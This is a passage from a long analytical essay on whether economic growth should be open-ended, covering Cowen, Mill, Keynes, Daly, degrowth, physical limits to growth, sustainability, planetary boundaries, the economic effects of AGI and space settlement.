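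Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Income that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years and is about seven times higher after a century. At 1 per cent it is only 2.7 times higher after a century. Cowen writes in *The Case for the Longer Term* that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Someone who discounts future wellbeing by 3 per cent a year would count a benefit a century away at about 5 per cent of its value. Cowen counts it in full, so for him small gains in the growth rate outweigh most other considerations. He also thinks growth avoids the usual problem of weighing winners against losers, because life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone.

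He means more by wealth than gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. His term is Wealth Plus, which he defines as the total value produced over a period (quoted in Schwarz 2019) and which includes leisure and a healthy environment. This broader definition makes the aim more attractive but less neutral. The Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a review of the book, objects that people can't be expected to agree on what Wealth Plus contains. Two governments could both promise to maximise it and then disagree about whether a forest is worth more than the motorway that would replace it.

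Cowen admits that economists know much more about which policies damage growth than about which ones raise it. This matters because the enormous multiples come only from a lasting change in the growth rate. A reform that raises output by 2 per cent once leaves it 2 per cent higher a century later, while one that permanently raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent leaves it more than two and a half times as high. He also worries that progress may tend to reverse itself, in which case there would be no lasting benefits to pursue.

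The sociologist Joshua Kim accepted the arithmetic but asked why, if our grandchildren will be much richer than us anyway, some of today's wealth shouldn't go to people who are poor now. Cowen replied that wise spending on education also raises growth, so growth and helping the poor conflict less than Kim thought. The philosopher Agnes Callard compared helping people in the far future to choosing a present for a teenager you last saw when they were a toddler. Cowen proposed leaving them good institutions, which are likely to be useful in many different futures. But courts and universities would be just as worth maintaining in an economy that had stopped growing.

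The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth makes people more tolerant. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against one another. They can't all do better than their neighbours, but in a growing economy most can do better than they used to, and then they mind less if other groups catch up. When living standards stagnate, people become less generous to the poor and more hostile to minorities and immigrants. Friedman traced this pattern historically in several Western countries, though he acknowledged that the Great Depression made American politics more generous.

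His argument supports growth at every level of wealth, since it depends on incomes continuing to rise. It is hard to tell whether the argument applies to a planned stationary state, because the stagnations he studied were all unexpected and unwelcome. Japan offers some reassurance, as it has remained a stable democracy even though its income per person has grown slowly since the early 1990s.

The needs of the poor are a stronger reason for growth. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. At 2 per cent growth, an income of $3 a day rises to $22 after a century. At 7 per cent, which several Asian countries sustained for decades, the same rise takes 29 years.

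Poverty is a weaker argument for growth in rich countries than in poor ones. Giving all 800 million people in extreme poverty $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, so the world can already afford it. But governments haven't done it, and cash alone doesn't build power stations or train nurses. Growth in the countries where poor people live is therefore hard to replace.

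### Mill, Keynes and Rawls on having enough

Economists before John Stuart Mill mostly dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith, for instance, assumed that ordinary people would live poorly in a stationary economy. But in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill expected the stationary state to be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition".

Mill thought that knowledge, culture and morals would improve faster once population and capital had stopped growing, because people would no longer be preoccupied with getting ahead. He thought inventions would continue, but would shorten the working day instead of increasing output. If productivity rose by 2 per cent a year and output stayed level, a 40-hour week would fall to 20 hours after 35 years and to about five and a half hours after a century.

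Mill preferred a stationary economy partly because he disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of commercial life. He saw little benefit in the rich doubling their consumption. He also valued solitude and wild nature, and feared that farmers would plough up every patch of wild land. He relied on smaller families and a more equal distribution of property, helped by a cap on what anyone could inherit, to keep people comfortable without growth.

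These are judgments about how to live, and someone who loves crowds and competition could reject them. Mill also made two exceptions. Poor countries still needed more production, and no country could fall far behind its neighbours without risking its independence.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, provided that there were no major wars and no great increase in population. He expected this growth to solve humanity's economic problem, or come close to solving it, and thought three-hour shifts might then be enough to satisfy people's wish to work. Income per person in Britain has more than quadrupled since 1930, despite a world war, but full-time employees there still work more than 35 hours a week.

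Keynes anticipated part of the reason. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have, such as hunger, from the desire to be superior to others. He thought growth could satisfy those needs, but that the desire for superiority might be insatiable.

John Rawls thought the purpose of saving was to establish and maintain just institutions. Each generation should leave the next enough capital for that, but saving can fall to zero once the institutions are secure. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he explained that his principle of favouring the worst-off does not require their prospects to rise for ever, and that a just society could be in Mill's stationary state. Cowen traces Rawls's interest in the stationary state to a fear that heavy saving would impoverish the first generation, which includes some of the poorest people who will ever live. Rawls's position also gives growth a stopping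 point, which clause B lacks, but only people who share his view of what wealth is for will accept that stopping point.

### Steady-state economics

Mill hoped people would choose to end economic growth. The Romanian-American economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in 1971 that physical limits would eventually force them to. He based his argument on entropy, roughly a measure of how dispersed energy is and therefore how little work people can get from it. Burning a lump of coal disperses its energy into the surroundings as heat, so nobody can burn the coal again, even though no energy has been destroyed.

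Production works the same way. An economy turns concentrated fuels and ores into goods, and eventually into scattered waste and low-grade heat. *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* quotes his description of this as a "continuous transformation of low entropy into high entropy". Sunlight brings in new energy, but only at a limited rate, so economic activity is limited too.

Georgescu-Roegen extended the argument to materials, which is more controversial. Jones points out in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* that recyclers can recover scattered metal if they have enough energy. So energy is the tighter limit in principle, although recovering the last few grams of a metal may take far more energy than the metal is worth.

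His student Herman Daly turned these ideas into steady-state economics. Daly's central concept was throughput, the flow of matter and energy from nature through the economy and back to nature as waste. He wanted societies to choose a sufficient population and stock of goods, and then maintain both with as little throughput as possible. In 1990 he set out three rules:

- Use renewable resources, such as fish and timber, no faster than they regenerate.
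- Use non-renewable resources, such as oil, no faster than people develop renewable substitutes.
- Release waste no faster than the environment can absorb it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 units of oil and burns 50 a year, so its oil will last 20 years. To follow the second rule, it must add at least 2.5 units of yearly renewable supply each year, so that it has 50 when the oil runs out. The rules don't prohibit GDP growth, because a country could earn more from the same throughput by making better things.

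Daly's limits require enforcement. In the 1970s he proposed that governments auction quotas for extracting resources, set a maximum as well as a minimum income, and issue tradable licences to have children. The licences especially show that a stationary economy isn't a neutral default, since they would restrict one of the choices many people value most. Georgescu-Roegen objected that even a stationary economy uses up minerals and so can't last forever.

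### Degrowth and agrowth

Daly wanted to stop throughput from growing. Giorgos Kallis and Jason Hickel, two leading advocates of degrowth, think rich countries already use too much and should plan to use less, a view Pope Francis partly endorsed in 2015. A recession also reduces output, but it is unplanned, and the unemployed suffer most. Degrowth advocates would shorten working hours, provide basic incomes and public services, and scale back production that does more harm than good. Fitzpatrick (2024) counted 530 proposals in the degrowth literature, 380 of them specific policy instruments.

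The choice depends largely on whether decoupling, which means increasing output without increasing environmental damage, is possible. In Mongabay's *Researchers make the case for shift from economic growth to human well-being* (2025), Kallis argues that a growing economy will use more matter and energy because producing goods and services means transforming matter. A study by Hickel and Jefim Vogel, reported in The Ecologist's *Post-growth offers climate hope*, found that no high-income country had cut emissions fast enough for the Paris climate agreement while its economy grew.

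Degrowth would help with this, but less than one might expect. Suppose a country must cut emissions by 7 per cent a year. If its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by 8.8 per cent a year. With no growth, they must fall by 7 per cent. If output shrinks by 2 per cent a year, they must still fall by 5.1 per cent, so most of the cut would still have to come from cleaner technology.

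The economist Jeroen van den Bergh proposes "agrowth", which means ignoring GDP as a target because it is a poor measure of welfare. He argues that governments should neither pursue GDP growth nor try to reduce GDP. They should adopt good policies, such as a high enough price on carbon, and accept whatever happens to GDP. He has also criticised degrowth as ambiguous. Economics Observatory's *Degrowth* notes the reply that some ambiguity is natural in a social science that deals openly with values.

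Agrowth, which means ignoring GDP, assumes less than either growth or degrowth, but a government that adopted it would still have to pay pensions. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, points out that pension plans, mortgages and social insurance all rely on growth. Growth also lets politicians postpone arguments about inequality by promising everyone more later.

Kallis, Hickel and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies of post-growth economics in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in January 2025. According to Mongabay, they recommend basic incomes, job guarantees and health care, with taxes on wealth and carbon to help pay for them. The sociologist Bram Büscher, who was not involved, called the review one of the most comprehensive overviews of the field, but asked how governments could fund these measures without growth. Kallis acknowledged that politics was moving in the opposite direction.

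The quality of the research is also in dispute. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in their titles. Seventeen used formal models, 31 analysed quantitative data, and 23 analysed qualitative data such as interviews. The review classified the other 490, or 87 per cent, as opinion. Only a few studies examined public support, and most of those concluded that degrowth was not politically feasible.

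In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) objected that searching only titles misses much of the best work. One excluded paper simulates green growth, social-equity policies and degrowth, and uses the word "degrowth" 32 times in seven pages. The researcher Julia Steinberger said that only two of the 33 papers from her large degrowth project would have qualified, although about half of the 33 involved data analysis or modelling. Parrique added that theory is not mere opinion, and that a review focused on climate policy leaves out the movement's other aims, such as equality and democracy.

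The objection about titles is convincing, so the 87 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole field. Van den Bergh also isn't a neutral reviewer, since agrowth competes with degrowth, though supporters of degrowth wrote the earlier reviews. But Parrique concedes that no country has yet attempted a coordinated reduction of production and consumption. Studies of resource use can show why rich countries might need one, but not whether a democracy could carry it out without mass unemployment or a revolt by voters.

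### How long physical growth can last

Tesla hopes to eliminate scarcity, but its principle that growth is infinite is false for anything physical, and the limits are closer than most people guess.

Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts of power. Murphy assumes that this grows by 2.3 per cent a year, close to the historical rate, which multiplies it by ten each century. After about 400 years, people would be using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the power people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, t years after 2000, as

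T = [(961 + 0.1 × 10^(t/100)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

Here 961 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs and 0.1 is the waste heat in 2000, both in watts per square metre of the Earth's cross-section. The constant σ, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 allows for greenhouse gases. The formula gives about 15°C today, 21°C after 300 years and 65°C after 400, and it reaches the boiling point of water after about 430 years. Murphy uses the calculation to show that the trend must end, not to forecast these temperatures.

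Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, reply that income can grow faster than power use. From 1965 to 2020, world population grew by 1.54 per cent a year, income per person by 1.73 per cent and output per unit of power by 1.2 per cent, so power use grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2 = 2.07 per cent a year. If population and power use stayed level and efficiency kept improving at that rate, income per person could still grow by 1.2 per cent a year.

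Abbot and Malani also built a model in which workers discover new ideas, but each discovery makes the next one harder. The results depend heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Waste heat stops growth in less than 100 years with one plausible value and never with another, where "never" means not for at least a thousand years. That qualification seems wise, because after a thousand years of growth at 1.2 per cent, each unit of power would have to produce about 150,000 times as much value as it does today. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient.

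The table assumes that power use starts at 18 trillion watts and grows at a constant rate.

| Growth in power use | Years until it equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | Years until it equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 1,840 | 6,150 |
| 2% a year | 460 | 1,550 |
| 10% a year | 96 | 320 |
| 30% a year | 35 | 117 |

Expansion into space would get round the limits on Earth, but it could not keep growth exponential, contrary to what Jones, a NASA engineer, writes about settling the galaxy. If settlers spread in all directions at a fixed speed v, the volume they can have reached after t years is (4/3)π(vt)³, which grows at a rate of 3/t whatever the speed. That rate is 3 per cent after 100 years, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. Once the settlers reach the top and bottom of the galaxy's thin disc, it drops to about 2/t.

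A civilisation that used the Sun's whole output and increased its power use by 2 per cent a year would need a second Sun's worth after 35 years. The nearest star system is 4.3 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 43 years just to get there. At the same growth rate, a civilisation would go from using one-eighth of the solar system's resources to using all of them in 105 years, which is why one proposal is to stop at an eighth.

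### Growth in quality

None of this directly limits growth in the value of what people produce. For example, a better novel needs no more paper than a bad one. Murphy agrees that innovation and qualitative improvement can continue, but he thinks physical limits would eventually stop GDP from growing.

If the physical half of the economy stopped growing while the total still grew tenfold each century, its share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to income. Murphy finds this absurd because one person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

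This is less absurd than he suggests. Farming now accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American economy, and nobody has gained control of the food supply. Competition and law can keep a necessity cheap as long as there is enough of it.

The problem is harder to avoid over longer periods. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2 per cent growth for 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He adapted the argument from Robin Hanson. In Hanson's version, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, the economy doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Even the economist Noah Smith, responding to Murphy in Noahpinion's *Murphy's Law*, accepts that exponential growth can't continue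 for ever.

Some readers told Karnofsky that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. He answered in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by imagining a second of bliss worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds, 2 per cent annual growth would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold.) He doesn't claim to have proved that growth must stop, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend that is a few centuries old to last for thousands of years.

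So exponential growth in physical output must end, and exponential growth in value almost certainly must too. Improvement can continue after both have ended. A society that starts with 100 units of value and adds 2 every year grows by 2 per cent at first and by only 0.1 per cent after 950 years, but it keeps getting better. As far as these calculations show, Mill's stationary state could improve in this way indefinitely.

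### Which arguments survive AGI

With AGI, the economy could reach the physical limits within a single lifetime. Karnofsky thinks that growth could accelerate dramatically if AI did the work of human minds, because people could then make more minds as easily as they make other goods. If output and power use both grew by 30 per cent a year, then after 35 years people would need as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight. Even if the whole galaxy were immediately available, an economy that doubled every year would reach Karnofsky's limit in about 250 years.

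The scarcity of labour would matter much less if computers could do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models such an economy. Once computers have taken over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, output rises in step with computing power and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages need not fall, but they can't rise above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

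Suppose that output rises a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. If today's output is 1, total wages would rise from 0.6 to 1, and capital owners' income from 0.4 to 99. Eliminating poverty would then be easy, but it would require sharing the proceeds. Mill's remark that rich countries need better distribution more than higher production would apply almost everywhere. Once everyone had enough, the needs of the poor would be a much weaker argument for growth.

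Friedman's argument would become less certain. He thinks people become more tolerant when their own living standards rise, and growth that went mainly to owners of capital might not have that effect. Cowen's argument would still hold as long as additional wealth improved people's lives, but it would apply over a shorter period, because growth that fast can't compound for long.

AGI would not end competition for status. However rich a society becomes, only one in ten people can be in its top tenth, and machines can't build more houses on the best stretch of coast. The desire for superiority that Keynes described could therefore drive growth long after everyone had enough, without making people happier on average.

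Military competition is the most serious obstacle to a stationary default. Suppose two rival countries start with equal output and each spend 3 per cent of it on defence. If one stops growing and the other grows by 2 per cent a year, after a century the first would have to spend about 22 per cent of its output to match its rival's defence budget. If AGI let the rival grow by 20 per cent a year, the first country would have to spend almost 19 per cent after ten years. Mill's exception for national independence would then apply to nearly every country.

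This kind of competition gives each country a reason to keep growing even if all of them would prefer to stop. A joint agreement to limit growth could remove that reason, but only if each country could check that the others were complying. Without such an agreement, a government that adopted a stationary economy would be relying on its neighbours' restraint to keep its independence.

A more defensible version of clause B would make growth the default wherever people are still poor. Elsewhere it would call for judging policies on their merits, as van den Bergh does, and limiting throughput, as Daly does, and it would treat the need to keep up with rivals as a problem to reduce by treaty.

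## Asking what growth does to nature

The charter's first two clauses, keeping every option open and raising output, are compatible only if growth doesn't close options. Environmentalists reject that premise because growth has already destroyed things nobody can bring back. Economists who accept the premise usually assume that people can replace lost nature with something else.

### Can wealth make up for lost nature?

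The economists Robert Solow and John Hartwick developed what is now called weak sustainability, the view that each generation should leave the next at least as much total capital, counting machines, knowledge and nature as different kinds of capital. In 1977 Hartwick showed that, under certain assumptions, a country with an exhaustible resource such as oil can keep consumption constant forever if it invests all the profit from extracting the resource in other capital. *Weak versus Strong Sustainability*, a textbook chapter, notes that Solow and Partha Dasgupta thought it neither important nor feasible to leave later generations exactly the same things.

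Defenders of strong sustainability, such as the steady-state economist Herman Daly, reply that some parts of nature have no substitute, so each generation must keep them intact however rich it becomes. Suppose an island grows rich over 50 years while pollution kills its coral reef. The table gives invented values in billions of dollars.

| | Today | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | 400 | 900 |
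| Knowledge and skills | 500 | 1,000 |
| Coral reef | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The island has done well by the weak standard, because its total wealth has risen by 90 per cent and richer people can do more, but it has failed by the strong standard, because machinery cannot bring back the reef. Supporters of the two standards can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the island has kept its options open.

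Each side is right about part of what a reef does. The islanders can farm fish and build a sea wall, but they can't recreate species that lived only there.

The reef's value of 100 is also open to question. Suppose the islanders let the reef die, saved 300 on pollution controls and invested the money. They gained 200 if the reef was worth 100, but if people in 50 years would value it at 1,000, they lost 700 and the decision would fail the test of weak sustainability too. Applying the weak standard properly therefore requires forecasting what much richer people would pay for a reef they have never seen.

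In Solow's own 1974 model, an economy can maintain its output with less and less of a natural resource by adding capital, but it always needs some of the resource. With a fixed workforce, output is proportional to K^a × R^b, where K is capital and R is the yearly use of the resource. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the economy can offset a halving of R with 26 per cent more capital. After ten halvings, R is about a thousandth of what it was, and the economy needs about ten times its original capital. But if R is zero, output is zero however much capital the economy has.

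Strong sustainability can be too strict. The economist Wilfred Beckerman objected that it would forbid any use of oil or ore, a reading that Daly called "absurdly strong sustainability". Figge explains in *Capital Substitutability* that defenders of strong sustainability usually let people use these resources if they develop a renewable substitute, as Daly's rules require. A country that follows Hartwick's rule can invest its oil profits in hotels, but Daly's rules would require it to develop another source of energy.

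Neumayer (2003), in *Weak versus strong sustainability*, treats substitution as the key question in the debate and asks whether science can settle it. Science probably cannot, because the answer depends on what people will invent and value in the future. Option value still favours strong sustainability for things that are irreplaceable and cheap to keep, since a country that keeps its reef can develop the coast later, but this argument is weaker when poor people need the coast now.

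### Nature that nobody uses

People can hold either view of sustainability while caring only about human welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Environmental Ethics*, the field emerged in the early 1970s by challenging that attitude and asking whether nature has value of its own.

Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, made the best-known case that nature matters in its own right. In The Ethics Centre's retelling of his thought experiment, *The last man on Earth*, the last human being spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. He harms no other person, present or future. The philosopher Katie McShane, using a version in which the last person destroys the natural world by pushing a button, explains that this person does nothing wrong if nature matters only because it serves human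 interests. Most people feel that the act is wrong, and early environmental ethicists concluded that nature must have value independent of human interests.

In another of Routley's examples, which bears directly on open-ended growth, the last man is an industrialist with automated factories. He makes cars from recycled materials and scraps them almost immediately, because this increases gross world product.

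The last-man argument is not conclusive. Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what it does and doesn't show. Someone who cares about animals can condemn the killing because it deprives them of future life, without valuing plants or ecosystems. Someone else might think the act reveals a destructive character, as burning a painting nobody will ever see would. To isolate the value of nature itself, one has to imagine a planet with only plants and microbes, and many people's intuitions are weaker in that case.

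In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester Aldo Leopold proposed a land ethic that extends the moral community to soils, waters, plants and animals. Under this ethic, an action is right if it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess distinguished shallow ecology, which fights pollution and shortages for people's sake, from deep ecology, which in principle gives all living things an equal right to flourish. *Ethics and the Environment* describes deep ecologists as wanting a completely new way of thinking about nature. Naess later argued that people may reduce the richness of life only to meet vital needs, which would rule out much of the growth in rich countries. The philosopher Holmes Rolston III thought that a tree has a good of its own whether or not anyone notices, and that species and ecosystems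 matter because they produce such lives.

People can value a forest for its own sake, even if no value would exist without people. A common objection is that such values are human projections, since a forest doesn't value anything. Routley and Routley criticised moral philosophers for building theories to justify an exclusive concern with human interests. They compared the objection to a bad argument for egoism, that all my choices must be selfish because they express my preferences. A mother's love for her child is her own attitude, but it is still about the child. This comparison answers the objection, but it doesn't give someone who doesn't value the forest a reason to start.

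A more troubling objection is that such an ethic can rank ecosystems above people. Hunters shoot deer to protect a forest, and the same reasoning could justify culling humans, since eight billion humans do far more damage than deer. The philosopher Tom Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism" for this reason. J. Baird Callicott, who defends the land ethic, replied that duties to the land add to older duties to other people and don't cancel them. His reply rules out culling humans, but the more often duties to people come first, the less the land ethic can restrain growth.

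The philosopher Bryan Norton took a middle position. He thought that concern for people would support much the same policies as a belief that nature is valuable in itself, as long as that concern covered later generations and the ways nature can improve people's values. So far he has mostly been right, because people still depend on nature for food, water and a stable climate.

### How much damage growth is doing

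Since 2009, researchers have tracked nine natural systems that keep the Earth stable and set a planetary boundary for each, the edge of its safe range. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now reviews them every year. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) found that people had breached seven boundaries. All seven are at their worst recorded levels, according to Muser Press's *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026).

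DW reports three breaches in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Part of the increase reflects better measurement, because in 2009 researchers could not yet put numbers on every boundary. The table shows some of the 2026 readings from Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026). For forests and ozone, lower figures are worse.

| Measure | 2026 | Boundary | High-risk line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 426 | 350 | 450 |
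| Extinctions a year per million species | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of plant growth that people take | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| Original forest still standing | 64% | 78% | 54% |
| Ozone layer, Dobson units | 286 | 277 | 263 |

If there are 8 million species and 100 per million go extinct each year, the world loses 800 species a year. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four systems in the high-risk zone: climate, living things, nutrient flows and synthetic substances such as plastics. The ozone layer is within its boundary because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it, although its recovery has slowed.

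Crossing a boundary raises the risk of lasting damage but doesn't make disaster certain, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment. The framework fits strong sustainability because it doesn't let a good ozone reading compensate for extinctions. But it mainly protects conditions that people need, so a world could stay within all nine boundaries and still lose much that Naess or Rolston would want to save.

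Whether growth must make these readings worse depends on whether damage can be decoupled from output. Decoupling is relative when damage grows more slowly than output, and absolute when damage falls as output rises. The world has achieved relative decoupling for carbon dioxide. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) shows that emissions per dollar of output have fallen for more than 60 years while total emissions have kept rising.

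Global CO2 emissions are close to a plateau. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) says a small rise remains possible. Emissions from land use, such as peat fires, are rising, so the total will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Growth in total emissions has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent over the past decade. At the current rate, the remaining allowance for 1.5°C of warming, 150 billion tonnes, will run out in about three and a half years.

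Many countries have done better than the world as a whole. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* counts 40 economies that cut fossil emissions significantly while growing between 2016 and 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous decade. The 35 countries in the previous year's count produced about 27 per cent of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), which examined 113 countries, also found that economies growing while cutting emissions made up a rising share of the world economy. Absolute decoupling is possible for carbon, but it has not yet been fast or widespread enough to bring down the world total.

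Progress on materials has been weaker. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2024 that people extract about 107 billion tonnes of materials a year, up from 30 billion in 1970. World output grew about fivefold over that time, so each dollar of output now takes perhaps 30 per cent less material, but total extraction has more than tripled.

### What advanced AI could settle

Optimists hope that advanced AI will end the conflict between growth and nature by making energy clean and production efficient, or by moving industry off Earth. This is plausible for pollution. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electrification could cut about 60 per cent of global emissions at little or no extra cost. The other 40 per cent comes from sources that are harder to clean up, such as aviation, industrial heat and farming, where AI could help find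 cheaper methods.

But AI could also speed up growth. If the world eliminated the easier 60 per cent of emissions at once, and the rest grew with output at 2 per cent a year, emissions would return to today's level after 46 years. At 20 per cent growth, it would take five years. To prevent that, AI would have to clean up the harder sources faster than it expanded the economy.

Machines could also take carbon dioxide out of the air. New removal methods, not counting tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of each year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Offsetting a full year's emissions would require at least 17,500 times as much capacity. Reaching that capacity would take 37 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year, or about 14 if it doubled every year.

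AI could also free a lot of land by making it cheap to produce food in factories. Farming occupies almost half of the world's habitable land, mostly for livestock. Forests could return to the freed land, depending on what else people wanted it for.

Moving industry off Earth would relieve some pressures on nature and add others. Musk's plan to launch a million tons of satellites a year would take about 27 launches a day, each carrying 100 tons. Globaia notes that rockets and falling debris already put nitrogen oxides and particles into the middle atmosphere, with poorly understood effects on ozone. Factories in space would do little to reduce the land used for farming, and they raise the separate question of wilderness beyond Earth.

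Even complete technical success would not preserve wildness. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1995) thought that nowhere in Europe was still wild enough for people to learn what nature would do if they did nothing, an idea she took from the writer Wendell Berry. She estimated that 5 or 6 per cent of the land in the United States was still wilderness. If AI systems tracked every wolf in a forest, vaccinated the sick ones and adjusted the streams to keep every species going, the forest might score better than it does today on every measure in the table, but it would be closer to a garden than a wilderness.

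Wildness is a matter of degree, since climate change reaches every forest and people have managed many apparently wild landscapes for thousands of years. AI could help preserve wild land by reducing how much land people need, but people would still have to leave some land alone, even when they could improve it.

AI could also end the alliance that Norton described. If machines could supply clean air, food and medicines without help from living things, people would no longer have to protect an unremarkable swamp to meet their own needs. Those who value nature for its own sake would still want to keep the swamp, while others might see no reason to, so the disagreement over the last man would become a practical one.

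The conflict between deep ecologists and people who want to end wild-animal suffering would also remain. When a pasture turns back into forest, an environmentalist sees a recovery, but someone concerned for the animals may see many more mice and frogs, most of which will die young. That person may prefer the forest with the vaccinated wolves. If governments added a clause on protecting nature to the charter, they would have to choose between these aims or divide the land between them.

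## Checking which options expansion into space closes

Supporters of clause C, under which governments should settle other star systems, can present it as a way to carry out clause A and keep every option open. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a career-advice charity, sets out the usual reasons for settling space. Settlements beyond Earth could survive a disaster that struck only one planet, and space contains almost unlimited raw materials. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars can support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer.

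A civilisation that never left Earth would therefore eventually lose all its options. But this is a reason to leave at some point in the next billion years, not to leave soon, and leaving can close options too.

### Protection against extinction

A settlement on another planet protects humanity from a disaster on Earth only if it can survive without Earth's help. Mars has a very thin atmosphere, toxic soil and about 50 times as much radiation at the surface as Earth, so a settlement there would need supplies from Earth for a long time. *An informal review of space exploration*, a forum post, argues that natural threats from space are so rare that humanity could wait 200 years and then settle space much more easily with better technology. It also argues that people probably couldn't protect colonies in the solar system from a hostile AI more capable than they are. A self-sufficient colony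 could still help humanity recover from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space colonies would add dangers. Anyone able to deflect asteroids from Earth could also direct one at it. Colonists would adapt to different environments and grow apart in their values and even their bodies, which could lead to war. A world government would have little need for a large army if it had no outside enemies, but it might become totalitarian if it faced hostile colonies. Deudney recommends giving up colonies and large structures in space for at least several centuries, while keeping satellites that check compliance with treaties. He accepts that humanity must leave Earth in the very long run.

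One reply is that a federation could include the colonies from the start. A radio message takes about four hours to reach Neptune, whereas in 1787 a letter could take weeks to cross the thirteen American states. This is a good answer for the solar system, although fast messages don't guarantee that colonists will obey the law. It doesn't work for other stars.

### What settlers can't take back

Sending a question to the nearest star system and getting an answer would take 8.6 years. At a distance of 100 light years, it would take two centuries, too long for any parliament or court to govern both places. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a ban on a powerful weapon, which humanity could then find far harder to agree on.

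The settlers' first laws may also last. The US Constitution has survived while the country's population grew more than eightyfold, and 80,000 Hours hopes a founding document for space could be as durable. But durable laws can preserve mistakes, and the Constitution protected slavery until after a civil war. Karnofsky, whom the guide quotes, thinks whoever runs the expansion might determine the settlements' values "in a way that is stable for many billions of years".

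MacAskill makes a similar point about property in *How to make the future better* (2025). He thinks it reasonably likely that the first country or company to grab resources in space will hold them indefinitely, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that first claims need not last. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today, because owners trade, inventors find substitutes and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib add that the usual argument for permanent lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed.

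Their reply is convincing as long as trade and the law can reach the owner. An American court broke up Standard Oil, but it couldn't have broken up a company that owned a star 100 light years away.

Machines could spread further than people and would be harder to stop. 80,000 Hours describes small, fast probes that would build settlements from blueprints and then make more probes. A single burst of launches might eventually settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. If a government changed its mind ten years after launching a probe at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a recall signal would take 90 years to catch up. At 99 per cent, it would take 990 years. A probe that stopped on the way would be easier to catch, but it could already have made copies. The signal would work only if the probes still accepted commands, and in that case someone else might be able to forge one.

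Settlers would also use up untouched places. Microbes from Earth could spread across Mars and make it much harder to find out whether the planet ever had life of its own. In *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* (2020), the philosopher James Schwartz argues that scientific knowledge is the strongest reason for going into space, and that the duty to pursue it should limit mining and settlement. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed parks on Mars where visitors would sterilise their suits and vehicles, keep to fixed routes and leave nothing behind.

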